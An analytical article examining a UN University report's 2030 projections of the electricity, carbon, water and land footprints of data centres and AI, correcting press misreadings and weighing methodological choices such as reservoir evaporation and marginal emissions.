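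### What the UN's news service got wrong

UN News, like the institute's press office, attributed the water needs of 1.3 billion people to AI alone. Its story of 4 June 2026, as Global Issues reprinted it, did the same with land, putting AI's footprint at more than 14,500 square kilometres. Both figures are for all data centres, although the story begins correctly, with 945 TWh as the consumption of data centres. Aczel and colleagues worked out separate figures for AI, which are about 40% as large:

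| Projection for 2030 | All data centres | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 945 TWh | 378 TWh |
| Carbon footprint | 399 million tonnes CO2e | 158 million tonnes CO2e |
| Water footprint | 9.3 trillion litres | 3.7 trillion litres |
| People whose minimum water needs this would meet | 1.3 billion | about 500 million |
| Land footprint | over 14,500 km² | 5,744 km² |

The story therefore overstated AI's water and land footprints by a factor of about 2.5. The correct figures are in the report's second chapter, but the executive summary gives an AI-only figure for electricity and not for water or land, so a journalist in a hurry could easily miss them.

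Using the agency's larger estimate for AI, 465 TWh, would narrow the gap but not close it. At the report's average of 9.86 litres per kWh, that electricity has a water footprint of about 4.6 trillion litres, enough for the minimum needs of some 630 million people, which is still less than half of 1.3 billion.

Aczel and colleagues attribute 40 million tonnes of CO2e, just over 900 billion litres of water and 1,400 km² of land to AI in 2025. They note that if AI were a country, it would have ranked 39th in the world for electricity use, ahead of Finland and Belgium. Adding AI's share of data-centre cooling would raise all of these figures by about half.

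### How large is this beside the world's electricity use?

The world used about 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*. By the agency's figures, data centres used 1.7% of that, and AI used about 0.5%. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reported that the agency expects world consumption to reach 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centres would then use 2.8%, which is the "almost 3%" in the UN University report. AI would use between 1.1% and 1.4%, depending on which estimate of its share is right.

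The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reported that data centres' electricity consumption rose by 17% that year, while the world's rose by 3%. Data centres made up about 70 TWh of the worldwide increase of more than 800 TWh. Spencer and Singh expect them to account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in electricity demand up to 2030, with industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and other uses making up the rest. Halting the construction of data centres would therefore slow the growth in the world's electricity use only a little.

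Data centres' share of electricity use varies widely between regions. In November 2025, Gartner forecast that it would rise from 4% to 7.8% in the United States by 2030, and from 2.7% to 5% in Europe. Total US electricity consumption is on course to grow by close to 2% in 2026, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* lists data centres among the main causes, along with air conditioning and industry.

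## What does the water figure measure?

The 9.3 trillion litres that Aczel and colleagues project for 2030 are indirect water use, meaning the water that power stations, reservoirs, mines and energy crops use up in supplying electricity. The figure doesn't include cooling at the data centres. Science Media Centre New Zealand confused the two when it introduced its experts' comments by saying that "the water used to cool AI data centers" would meet the whole world's drinking needs for 1.6 years.

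### How does each source of electricity use water?

Coal, nuclear and many gas plants boil water, drive a turbine with the steam, then cool the steam back into water. Some plants pump river water past the condenser once and return it slightly warmer. Others reuse the same cooling water and remove heat by evaporating some of the water in a cooling tower. The first kind withdraws far more water but consumes about 40% less. Mytton's *Data centre water consumption* gives the example of a coal plant that withdraws 132.5 litres per kWh and consumes only 0.53. Mining companies also use water to wash coal and keep down dust, and uranium enrichment uses water too.

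Water that passes through a hydroelectric dam's turbines returns to the river, but water also evaporates from the lake behind the dam. This loss can reach hundreds of litres per kWh for a wide, shallow lake in a hot country, but it is small for a deep lake in a cool valley.

Energy crops and trees take up water from the soil and release it through their leaves. That water may have fallen as rain, which hydrologists call green water, or farmers may have pumped it from a river or aquifer, which makes it blue water. Wind turbines and solar panels need no cooling. Solar panels have a small water footprint, mostly from manufacturing.

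Mekonnen, Gerbens-Leenes and Hoekstra (2015), in *The consumptive water footprint of electricity and heat*, estimated how much water each source consumed worldwide between 2008 and 2012. These are their results, converted to litres per kWh:

| Source | Share of electricity and heat | Water consumed, litres/kWh | Contribution to the average, litres/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and lignite | 41% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
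| Natural gas | 26% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hydropower | 14% | 54 | 7.5 |
| Nuclear | 11% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Firewood | 1% | 562 | 6.5 |
| Oil, wind, geothermal and solar | 7% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| All sources | 100% | 15.3 | 15.3 |

Hydropower and firewood supplied about 15% of the energy and accounted for more than 90% of the water. The firewood figure is high because it includes all the rain that forests take up while the wood grows. Forests would have taken up much of that rain even if nobody had cut the trees. Without firewood, the average drops to about 9 litres per kWh, and hydropower accounts for 85% of it.

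### Where do the 9.9 litres come from?

The 2019 study that the UN scientists cite took most of its water values from Mekonnen and colleagues, so it is reasonable to try applying those values to the current electricity mix.

Hydropower supplies about 14% of the world's electricity. At 54 litres per kWh, it contributes about 7.6 litres to the average. Coal, gas, nuclear and the other sources apart from bioenergy add about 1.1 litres. That leaves 1.2 litres for bioenergy, which supplies a little over 2% of the world's electricity, so its figure would have to be about 50 litres per kWh. This is close to 30 times the figure for coal, which roughly matches the report's comparison of the two.

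If this reconstruction is right, hydropower accounts for about 77% of the water figure, bioenergy for 12%, and everything else for 11%. The institute's earlier work on bitcoin is also consistent with it. Chamanara and Madani attributed 1.65 trillion litres of water to 173 TWh of electricity, or 9.5 litres per kWh. Hydropower supplied 16% of that electricity, so at 54 litres per kWh it would contribute 8.6 of the 9.5 litres.

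In the 2025 report from which the UN scientists took their 945 TWh, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including cooling, and will consume about 1.2 trillion litres in 2030. Each figure is about an eighth of the UN University's corresponding figure. The agency's studies of water and energy usually exclude evaporation from reservoirs, which probably explains most of the gap. Without hydropower and bioenergy, the reconstruction above gives about 1 trillion litres for 945 TWh.

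### Should electricity carry all of a reservoir's evaporation?

Estimates of data centres' water footprint in 2030 therefore come out closer to 1 trillion litres or to 9 trillion depending mostly on how analysts count evaporation from the lakes behind dams. Many of these lakes also store water for irrigation, supply cities or hold back floods. If farmers would have needed the lake anyway, it seems unfair to attribute all its evaporation to electricity.

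Mekonnen and colleagues attributed all of a reservoir's evaporation to electricity if power was its main purpose, half if power was the second purpose, and a third if it was the third. They acknowledged that dividing the water by the economic value of each purpose would be fairer, but they had no worldwide data on those values. Aczel and colleagues don't mention any rule for dividing the evaporation. If only half as much were attributed to hydropower, the average would fall from 9.9 to about 6 litres per kWh, and the total for 2030 from 9.3 to about 5.7 trillion litres.

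The hydropower estimate has other problems. Mekonnen and colleagues lacked data on many small reservoirs, which makes their figure too low, but they also assumed that every reservoir is full all year, which makes it too high. They also counted all the evaporation from each reservoir, although the land under it already lost some water through soil and plants before the dam was built. Some hydrologists subtract this earlier loss and get much lower results.

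A reservoir's location matters even more. In the 2015 data, Africa produced only 3% of the world's hydropower but accounted for 29% of hydropower's water footprint, because some very large African reservoirs are in hot, dry places. Analysts who multiply by a global average therefore attribute some of the evaporation from these reservoirs to servers in Virginia and Frankfurt.

The report's country figures suggest that this makes the total too high. Nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States, where Aczel and colleagues put the water footprint of electricity at least 43% below the global average. If half of the electricity is used there, using the US figure for that half would cut the total by at least a fifth. Similar corrections for countries such as Brazil, Canada, Switzerland and Sweden would raise the total, because their footprints are more than double the average.

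An average is also a poor guide to how much new data centres will change water consumption. Evaporation from an existing lake depends on its surface area and the weather, and hardly at all on who buys the electricity. By the report's method, the extra 497 TWh that data centres will use in 2030 adds 4.9 trillion litres. If power companies generated all of it with new gas plants, the extra consumption would be about 0.4 trillion litres, and with wind or solar it would be lower still.

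But it's also wrong to leave reservoirs out altogether, as the energy agency seems to do. Water that evaporates from a desert reservoir never reaches the farms and wetlands downstream, and governments built many dams mainly for power. If growing demand for electricity leads them to build more, that demand will have caused the new evaporation. The fairest approach would be to publish the total with and without reservoirs, since no rule for dividing the evaporation is clearly correct.

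### How do data centres use water for cooling?

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Evaporating water is an efficient way to remove it, because each litre carries away roughly 0.7 kWh. A data centre that relied entirely on evaporation would therefore use about 1.5 litres of water for every kWh of heat.

Real data centres differ widely in their water use. *The Water Footprint of Data Centers* (Ristic, Madani and Makuch, 2015) cites a Hewlett-Packard estimate that a one-megawatt data centre can consume 68,000 litres a day for cooling, or 2.8 litres per kWh. A typical data centre then used about as much electricity for cooling and other overheads as for its servers, so there was more heat to remove. Many newer ones use outside air when the weather is cool enough and need water only on hot days.

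Operators can also avoid evaporation completely by using dry cooling. Fans blow air over a radiator, as in a car, and refrigeration equipment helps when the air is too warm, but this takes more electricity. Ristic and colleagues cite a Californian comparison of condensers, the parts of a cooling system that release heat outdoors. In a typical large building, air-cooled condensers used 440,000 kWh a year and water-cooled ones used 190,000 kWh.

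In a closed-loop system, liquid circulates through sealed pipes, so the operator fills them once and then tops them up. Such systems suit AI data centres, which can have up to 30 times the power density of conventional ones, according to ÖAW-ITA's *Nachhaltige KI-Rechenzentren* (2025), a briefing for the Austrian parliament. Air alone can't easily carry away that much heat from such a small space. But the loop only moves the heat from the chips to the edge of the building, where the operator has to release it with a dry cooler, which needs more electricity, or a cooling tower, which evaporates water. A town therefore can't tell from the term "closed loop" how much water a data centre will need.

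Ristic and colleagues illustrate the trade between water and electricity with four ways of cooling a data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. All four also use outside air when it is cool enough. "Evaporative" here means that the system cools the incoming air by adding moisture to it. The figures are for one large cooling unit over a year, in millions of litres:

| Design | Water for cooling | Water for electricity | Total |
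|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative, with air-cooled condenser | 0.2 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Evaporative, with water-cooled condenser | 0.9 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Not evaporative, with air-cooled condenser | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Not evaporative, with water-cooled condenser | 1.7 | 9.0 | 10.7 |

The design that uses no water on site comes third, because it needs about 23% more electricity than the best one. But this result depends on an estimate that generating electricity in Arizona consumes almost 30 litres of water per kWh. If the real figure is below about 3.3 litres, the dry design uses the least water in total. Mytton gives an American average of 2.18 litres per kWh for 2015, which would favour dry cooling. More recent research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gives about 4.5 litres per kWh for the electricity that American data centres use, which would favour the first design in the table. The best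 way to save water can depend on how analysts count evaporation from reservoirs.

Water use also changes with the weather and the time of day. *A Dataset for Research on Water Sustainability* (2024) provides hourly estimates of direct and indirect water use for major American cities and states from 2019 to 2023, so that operators can look for better times and places to run their computing.

Reducing total water use may not help the people near the data centre. A company in Phoenix that switches from dry to evaporative cooling may save water at a distant reservoir but take more from the local supply.

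### How much water do data centres use directly?

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has the best national estimate. American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, and generating their electricity consumed almost 800 billion litres. Cooling therefore made up about 8% of the total. The laboratory's figure for electricity, 4.5 litres per kWh, falls within the range that Aczel and colleagues' comparison implies for the United States, so the UN University's American figure looks reasonable, and most of the doubt concerns the global average.

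Companies report very different amounts of water use. Amazon disclosed that its data centres used 2.5 billion gallons (about 9.5 billion litres) worldwide in 2025, or 0.12 litres per kWh, according to a Verge report summarised in FeedBagel's *UN Report Warns Data Centers Could Consume 9.3 Trillion Liters of Water*. The company said this was seven times better than the industry average. Critics replied that Amazon's chart compared all its data centres with Google's more power-hungry AI facilities, which makes the comparison doubtful. Google reported using around 30 billion litres in 2024, or roughly 1 litre per kWh.

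Neither company's figure includes the water used to generate its electricity. At the American average of 4.5 litres per kWh, this would be almost 40 times Amazon's direct use of 0.12 litres. Efficient cooling is still worthwhile, but Amazon's figure covers only a small part of its water footprint.

Permits can overstate water use, because they only set a limit and a data centre may use far less. The permit for Google's site in Mesa, Arizona, allows more than half as much water as all of Amazon's data centres used in 2025. But forecasts can also be too low. Aczel and colleagues note that Microsoft's data centres at Middenmeer in the Netherlands consumed about 84 million litres in 2021, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million.

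Öko-Institut's *AI at the expense of climate protection* (2025) projected that data centres worldwide would use 664 billion litres of water for cooling in 2030, up from 175 billion in 2023. Adding the 2030 figure to the UN University's 9.3 trillion litres would raise the total by only about 7%, largely because the UN total includes so much evaporation from reservoirs. By the energy agency's method of counting, cooling makes up a much larger share, about a quarter of current consumption.

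Nobody can say exactly how much of this water is for AI. The economist Alex de Vries-Gao writes in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* that technology companies don't separate AI from other work in their environmental reports, and often disclose too little to establish even the total for their data centres. He estimated that AI's water footprint in 2025, direct and indirect, could be between 313 and 765 billion litres. The UN scientists' figure of just over 900 billion litres, which excludes cooling, is above that range.

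### How does the total compare with other uses of water?

People withdraw roughly 4,000 trillion litres of fresh water a year, and farming takes about 70% of it. Much of the water that factories and households withdraw returns to rivers, while most irrigation water evaporates or ends up in crops. Farming's share of consumption is therefore higher, usually 80 to 90%.

The UN University's figure is more fairly compared with water consumption, since the values behind it seem to measure consumption. Estimates of human consumption of water from rivers, lakes and aquifers range from about 1,000 to 2,000 trillion litres a year. On the institute's projection, data centres would account for 0.5 to 0.9% of that in 2030, and AI alone for less than 0.4%. These shares are probably too high, because the data centre figure includes evaporation from reservoirs, while most estimates of human consumption leave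 out some or all of it.

If farmers consume 1,000 trillion litres of water a year, improving irrigation enough to cut that by 1% would save 10 trillion litres, slightly more than the projected footprint of all data centres in 2030. The world therefore isn't about to run short of water because of AI. Data centres still can't ignore the problem, since farming produces food and water saved on a farm in India doesn't help a town in Arizona.

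### Why can't a global total show scarcity?

Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from. The harm from using a litre of water depends on where and when it is taken. A litre from a full river in Norway in spring may harm nobody, while a litre from an overused aquifer in a dry summer may leave less for a farm or a household. Adding the two together gives a correct volume but does not measure the harm.

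Mekonnen and colleagues cite research showing that in half of the world's river basins, people consume more surface water and groundwater than is sustainable during at least part of the year. To find out whether data centres make this worse, researchers need to know how much water the centres use in each basin each month. They also need to trace where the fuel for the centres' electricity comes from. France imports uranium from Canada and Niger, for instance, so some of the water footprint of a data centre near Paris is in those countries.

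Evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when rivers are often low and other people need more too. The data centres at Middenmeer used 84 million litres during a severe drought, and local farmers objected. That amount is less than a hundred-thousandth of the UN University's projection for 2030.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by weighting each litre by how scarce water is where it was used. AWARE, a widely used method, uses weights from 0.1 to 100, so a litre in the driest places counts a thousand times as much as one in the wettest. Aczel and colleagues don't weight their litres. They map the water footprint of electricity by country, but this shows how much water a country's power supply uses, not whether the country can spare it.

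Some analysts start with location instead. Wu and Pisaroni's *Beneath the surface*, written for the credit rating agency S&P, examines data centres' exposure to water stress around the world. Xin Sun of the University of Groningen also thinks location is the main problem. Sun told the university in an interview about the UN report that AI could fit within planetary boundaries, "but not with the current geography of data centre expansion" (Vlek, 2026, *Does AI even fit within our planetary boundaries?*).

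### Are the hydrologists' objections fair?

Martina Flörke is right that readers can't trace the water data. Even with a likely source for the values, they can only guess how the figure treats reservoirs and rainwater. The institute should have explained these two choices, since they could change the result severalfold.

Petra Döll and Thorsten Wagener are also right that the report's wording doesn't clearly distinguish water withdrawal from consumption, but its figure of 9.9 litres per kWh probably measures consumption. Thermal power plants can withdraw more than 100 litres per kWh, so an average based on withdrawals would almost certainly be much higher.

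The vague wording is odd, because in 2015 Madani helped write a clear explanation of the terms "withdrawal", "consumption" and "footprint". He and his co-authors complained that researchers used them so inconsistently that their results were often impossible to compare.

Glismann also quotes Flörke as saying that the comparison with Sub-Saharan Africa's water needs won't stop the building of data centres in Africa. Wagener's alternative, a comparison with other industries at the same site, would be much more useful to a town deciding on a planning application. The African comparison is especially awkward if part of the footprint comes from African reservoirs that supply African homes and factories.

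There are still good reasons to publish an indirect figure. Companies rarely report the water used to generate their electricity, though the American research suggests that it usually far exceeds the water they use for cooling. Even an uncertain figure can discourage governments from cutting carbon in ways that harm rivers, a danger that Ristic and colleagues pointed out in 2015.

Sameer Shah, who teaches sustainability, thinks the debate about litres can miss the point. In *Improving “water efficiency” of data centres is a red herring*, published in Water Alternatives in October 2026 with contributions from Nicole Wilson and Cassandra Workman, Shah accepts that estimates of water use are valuable. But Shah thinks they encourage people to see the dispute as a technical problem with a technical solution, which lets companies install closed-loop cooling and declare the matter settled. Microsoft's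 chief executive said in June 2026 that a state-of-the-art data centre uses about as much water in a year as a restaurant.

Shah argues that many opponents would not be satisfied even if this were true. They may object to a data centre because of its effect on their town, or because they worry about inequality, health or cybersecurity, and water is often only the first objection they raise. Efficient cooling could even make things worse from their point of view by helping companies get permission to build faster.

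This claim is about politics and could well be right about some towns and wrong about others. One test would be whether data centres with dry cooling meet less opposition than those that evaporate water. But where the local supply is short, the amount of water used matters whatever else people dislike about the project, and a design that uses less is a real improvement.

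## How large are the carbon and land figures?

The world emitted 57.7 billion tonnes of CO2e in 2024, according to the UN Environment Programme. Aczel and colleagues project that data centres will emit 399 million tonnes in 2030, equal to about 0.7% of the 2024 total. AI would account for 158 million of those tonnes, or a little under 0.3% of the 2024 total. Science Media Centre Spain compared the data-centre figure with the UK's total emissions, which is about right, since the country emitted roughly 370 million tonnes in 2024. Airlines emit close to a billion tonnes of CO2 a year, cement makers about 2.4 billion and steelmakers almost 3 billion. In 2030 data centres would emit about two-fifths as much as aviation does now, and a sixth as much as cement.

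Comparisons with countries can mislead. Euronews' *Harvard-Studie* (2026) compared the emissions of 403 large American data centres with Denmark's, but Denmark produces less than 0.1% of the world's emissions. Growth is the better reason for concern, because data centres would add about 210 million tonnes a year between 2025 and 2030, while governments are trying to reduce the world's total.

The figure for AI alone is probably too high. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) estimates emissions from individual sites instead of a world total. The researchers listed 9,946 data centres from public records and picked out those that seemed equipped for AI, based on signs such as power capacity and liquid cooling. They then multiplied each site's electricity use by the carbon intensity of its own supply. They estimate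 that AI data centres emitted 20.4 million tonnes in 2024 and will emit 68.7 million in 2030 under current policies.

The UN University's estimate of 158 million tonnes is 2.3 times that of Xie and colleagues. Half of the gap comes from electricity, because Xie and colleagues expect AI data centres to use about 250 TWh and the UN University expects 378 TWh. The other half comes from carbon intensity, because Xie and colleagues use about 275 grams per kWh and the UN University uses the global average of 422. Xie and colleagues' electricity figure is probably too low, since they can't count AI in buildings for which there is no public information. Their carbon intensity is better for this purpose, because it reflects where the data centres are and allows for cleaner grids. Applying it to the UN University's 378 TWh gives 104 million tonnes, and applying it to the International Energy Agency's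 465 TWh gives 128 million. These totals leave out emissions from producing the fuel, which the UN University's figure seems to include.

### Why can new demand be dirtier than the average?

All these figures use average emissions, which are a grid's total emissions divided by the electricity it supplies. Marginal emissions are the extra emissions caused by extra demand. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that analysts commonly use marginal emissions to judge the effect of a change in demand.

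Average and marginal emissions differ because of how grid operators choose power stations. Wind and solar farms have no fuel costs, so they run whenever the weather allows, and nuclear plants run nearly all the time. When a new data centre starts drawing power, the operator usually has to turn up a plant with capacity to spare, which in the United States mostly means gas and sometimes coal. If a grid gets half its electricity from wind, at 11 grams per kWh, and half from gas, at 490, its average is about 250 grams, while an extra kWh from gas adds 490. But *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) points out that marginal emissions can be very low when there is more renewable power than the grid can use.

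*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, simulates these choices for the United States. For every hour from 2021 to 2025, its model calculates the cheapest combination of coal, gas and oil plants that would meet demand, once with data centres and once without. Data centres shifted generation towards more expensive and, in many cases, dirtier plants. The model ignores the cost of starting plants up and holds power trade between regions fixed, so its results are approximate.

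Over a longer period, companies can build new power stations, which changes how much carbon each extra kWh adds. *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026), a note from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares a mid-range forecast for American data centres with one in which their demand grows 30% faster. Few additional plants could be ready by 2030, so existing coal and gas plants would supply 55 to 85% of the extra electricity. Emissions from the US power sector would be roughly 120 million tonnes higher that year. The extra demand is around 200 TWh, so each extra kWh would add roughly 500 to 600 grams, compared with about 345 grams for the average American kWh in the UN University report.

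By 2035 there would be time to build new generating capacity, most of it solar and wind in Rhodium's most favourable scenario for clean energy and most of it gas in the least favourable. Power-sector emissions in 2035 would be 6 to 13% higher with faster data-centre growth than with slower growth, but still lower than in 2024.

Recent American figures fit the short-run picture. Spotlight PA (2026) reported official estimates that power-sector emissions rose by 4% in 2025 and coal generation by 13%, partly because of data centres. Another cause was a 58% jump in gas prices, which made coal the cheaper fuel, according to Latitude Media's *US emissions jumped in 2025 as more coal met power demand*. Solar generation grew by 34% in the same year.

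Using marginal emissions would therefore raise the UN University's carbon figure for the next few years, at least in the United States. It could lower the figure in the long run if most of the new electricity supply is clean.

### Gas turbines and delayed coal closures

A grid connection can take years, so some companies are building their own gas plants next to their data centres. Engineers call this "behind-the-meter" generation, because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter.

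These plants are often inefficient. In *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, Hausfather (2026) estimated that simple gas turbines emit about 705 grams of CO2e per kWh and gas engines about 740, including methane leaks. That is 63 to 80% more than average American grid power. Fuel cells emit only 7 to 10% more than the grid, as do combined-cycle plants, which use the waste heat from a gas turbine to generate more electricity. But developers seldom choose either, because they take longer to build or are hard to get. Hausfather's breakdown of the equipment developers plan to install is tentative, since they have disclosed it for only about 30% of the capacity.

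Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* reported that the research firm Cleanview had found around 60 planned data centres with a combined 97 gigawatts of their own generation, which would emit more than 200 million tonnes of CO2 a year. That estimate is cautious, because the same plants would emit two or three times as much if they ran constantly. Baddour (2026), in *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*, put the emissions of a handful of Texan projects at over 100 million tonnes. The two totals probably overlap, so adding them would count some emissions twice, and developers won't build everything they have announced.

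Xie and colleagues make a more cautious projection, in which on-site plants supply 20% of the electricity for American AI data centres in 2030. In Texas, a cleaner grid would cut these data centres' emissions in 2030 from about 17 million tonnes to 10 million, but on-site generation would bring them back up to 16 million. A gas plant that supplies only one data centre also can't reduce its output when the grid has spare wind power.

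Utilities are building gas plants too. Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, proposed a three-gigawatt plant to power data centres, according to Canary Media's *Virginia kept its climate law. Dominion sees a loophole*. Proctor (2026) reported in October, in *Virginia Officials Give Go-Ahead for 3-GW Dominion Energy Gas-Fired Power Station*, that Virginia officials had approved it. If the plant emitted 490 grams per kWh and ran 60% of the time, it would emit almost 8 million tonnes a year.

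Aczel and colleagues give another example from Virginia in a photo caption. They write, without citing a source, that the owners of the Clover coal plant have postponed its retirement until 2045 as demand from data centres grows, and that this is part of a wider pattern. Virginia's climate law requires Dominion, which co-owns Clover, to close its carbon-emitting plants by 2045, so the date itself may have little to do with AI. The emissions from the delay depend on how much the plant runs, since a coal plant kept in reserve for cold snaps emits far less than one that runs every day.

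### Does buying clean power cut emissions?

Large technology companies buy a lot of clean electricity, and some buy enough each year to match all their consumption. Under the most widely used accounting rules, they report two figures for the emissions from their electricity. The location-based figure uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid, while the market-based figure also counts the company's contracts for clean power.

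Suppose a data centre in Virginia uses 1 TWh a year from a grid that emits 350 grams per kWh. Its location-based emissions are 350,000 tonnes. If the company buys certificates for 1 TWh from a solar farm in another state, its market-based emissions fall to zero, but power stations in Virginia still supply the data centre, including at night.

The purchase reduces emissions only if it leads somebody to generate more clean power than they otherwise would. A long-term contract can do this by helping a developer borrow the money for a new wind farm. Certificates from an old hydroelectric dam do very little, because the dam would have run anyway. Among nuclear deals, Microsoft's agreement to buy power from a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island adds to the supply, whereas Amazon's contract with the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which was already running, mostly takes clean power that other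 customers would have used.

*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) cautions that certificates "do not necessarily reduce marginal grid emissions". But Carter and colleagues think some of the clean capacity due in the next decade is probably a direct result of data centre companies' purchases. They report that American companies of all kinds contracted for about 130 gigawatts of clean capacity between 2014 and 2025.

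The UN scientists multiply all electricity by the same global average, so their worldwide totals don't reflect these contracts. This is reasonable for a rough total and avoids crediting companies for contracts that add no clean power, but it also gives no credit for new solar farms that wouldn't exist without data centres.

### What does the land figure contain?

The 14,500 km² projected for 2030 covers land used for power plants, reservoirs, fuel extraction and energy crops, but not the data centres' own sites. Energy crops must account for much of it, because bioenergy needs so much land.

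The land figure for wind power depends on whether the analyst counts the whole wind farm or only the turbine foundations and access roads, which take up about 1% of it. Turbines stand hundreds of metres apart, and farmers can grow crops or graze animals between them. A reservoir or an opencast mine, by contrast, leaves no room for farming.

Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared land use around the world in the journal PLOS ONE in 2022. These are their approximate median values, with the area that 945 TWh a year would need if it all came from one source:

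| Source | Land, cm² per kWh generated in a year | Land for 945 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.7 | 70 km² |
| Wind, occupied land only | 13 | 1,200 km² |
| Natural gas | 41 | 3,900 km² |
| Hydropower | 65 | 6,100 km² |
| Coal | 100 | 9,500 km² |
| Solar farms | 200 | 19,000 km² |
| Wind, whole site | 1,200 | 113,000 km² |
| Energy crops | 5,800 | 550,000 km² |

Aczel and colleagues don't explain how they measure the land used by wind farms, but they associate onshore wind with a large land footprint. This makes sense only if they include the land between the turbines, since the land that wind farms physically occupy is smaller than coal's footprint. Some of the 14,500 km² is therefore probably farmland with turbines on it.

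Most of the values in this table are far higher than those that Ristic and colleagues used in 2019. Their source, the 2009 paper by McDonald and colleagues, gives 186 cm² for gas, but they used 6.2 cm², exactly a thirtieth. Their values for coal, nuclear and biomass differ from the source by the same factor. This seems to be because they spread each site's area over 30 years of electricity, which is a legitimate way to rank technologies but doesn't show how much land is in use at any one time.

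Without that division, the UN University's average of 153 cm² per kWh is no longer inexplicably high. Lovering's values and the current electricity mix give an average of about 70 cm² if all bioenergy comes from waste and wind farms are assigned only the land they physically occupy. The average rises to about 200 cm² if all bioenergy comes from crops, and higher still if the full area of wind farms is included. The report's figure is plausible, but other reasonable choices could halve or double it.

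Farming covers about 48 million km², of which roughly 16 million is cropland. The projected land footprint of all data centres would be 0.03% of farmland, or 0.09% of cropland. American farmers grow corn for ethanol on about 120,000 km², eight times the data centre figure, although part of that corn ends up as animal feed. Land is the least worrying of the three footprints globally, though a reservoir or solar farm can still matter a great deal to the people who live beside it.

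### Does the bioenergy comparison apply to data centres?

Aczel and colleagues' main example of a trade-off is replacing coal with bioenergy, which saves carbon but needs far more water and land. Their figure of 100 times as much land looks high, since both Lovering's and McDonald's values give a little under 60 times. The basic point is right for crops grown to be burned, but not for waste wood and straw, which need hardly any extra land.

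But data centre companies are mostly buying other kinds of power. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* cites an International Energy Agency projection in which renewables meet 45% of data centres' demand through 2035, gas 25% and nuclear 20%. Wind and solar make up most of the renewable growth. Using the carbon values from the 2019 study, the water values given earlier and Lovering's land values, replacing coal with these sources has quite different effects:

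| Replacing coal with | Carbon | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioenergy (Aczel and colleagues) | 72% less | over 30 times as much | 100 times as much |
| Solar farms | 94% less | much less | about twice as much |
| Wind | 99% less | almost none | an eighth as much, or 12 times with the gaps |
| Nuclear | 99% less | about a third more | under 1% as much |
| Natural gas | 40% less | about half | about two-fifths as much |

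Wind has a small footprint on all three measures if only the land its turbines occupy is counted. Solar needs more land than coal but emits less carbon and uses less water. Gas has a smaller footprint than coal on every measure, but it is the worst for the climate of the four energy sources that companies are buying. Hydropower would have been a better example than bioenergy, because it supplies far more electricity and its reservoirs can lose a lot of water to evaporation.

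David Kappel's complaint about solar power is therefore strong. According to Glismann, he also objected that the report emphasises the land renewables use and largely leaves out the land fossil fuels use. This is only partly fair, because the report's definition includes fuel extraction. But the report gives no separate figure for coal or gas, so readers can't see that coal needs about half as much land as solar. Coal companies also have to dig up new land as they exhaust each seam, while a solar farm can stay on the same site for decades.

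Solar panels don't always displace other land uses. Owners can put them on roofs, and a literature review by the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025), covers panels above crops, on peatland and floating on water. Counting all solar power as lost farmland would overstate how much farmland it displaces.

### Could AI save more than it emits?

The UN scientists write that AI could help run power grids and manage water, food and energy, but they don't estimate how much carbon this would save. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report on AI and energy estimates that wide adoption of existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035, or around 5% of energy-related emissions. In the report's central scenario, generating electricity for data centres emits about 300 million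 tonnes that year, less than a quarter as much.

This is an estimate of what is possible, not a forecast. The agency warned that nothing now under way would ensure such wide adoption, because many industries lack data, skills and digital equipment. Rebound effects could also cancel some of the savings, for example if self-driving cars drew passengers away from public transport. In a 2025 paper in npj Climate Action, Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated much larger savings of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They assumed that AI would help renewable power, electric cars and meat substitutes spread faster, but their spread depends at least as much on prices and policy as on software.

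Many of the uses the agency describes, such as adjusting a building's heating or planning delivery routes, also need far less computing than chatbots and video generators. Society could get most of those savings without most of the projected growth in data centres, so subtracting one figure from the other makes little sense.

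## Where do the costs fall, and who gets the benefits?

Two identical data centres can have very different footprints if one is in Indonesia and the other in Switzerland. Aczel and colleagues compared the power supplies of the 20 countries and territories that host the most data centres. These are some of the differences they found from the world average:

| Host | Carbon per kWh | Water per kWh | Land per kWh |
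|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 62% higher | – | – |
| India | 51% higher | – | – |
| China | 21% higher | – | – |
| United States | 18% lower | 43–66% lower | a fraction of the average |
| Germany | 24% lower | – | 2 to 4 times the average |
| Brazil | 77% lower | 191% higher | nearly 3 times the average |
| Sweden | about 90% lower | 110% higher | 2 to 4 times the average |
| Switzerland | 91% lower | more than double | – |
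| France | about 90% lower | – | – |
| United Kingdom | – | – | over 4 times the average |

A dash means that the value appears only as a bar in a chart, with no figure in the text. For water, the United States, Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore share one range.

Countries with a lot of hydropower have low emissions but large water footprints, because water evaporates from reservoirs. Aczel and colleagues warn about this kind of trade-off, but it is much less obvious in the United States, by far the largest host, which is below average on carbon, water and land.

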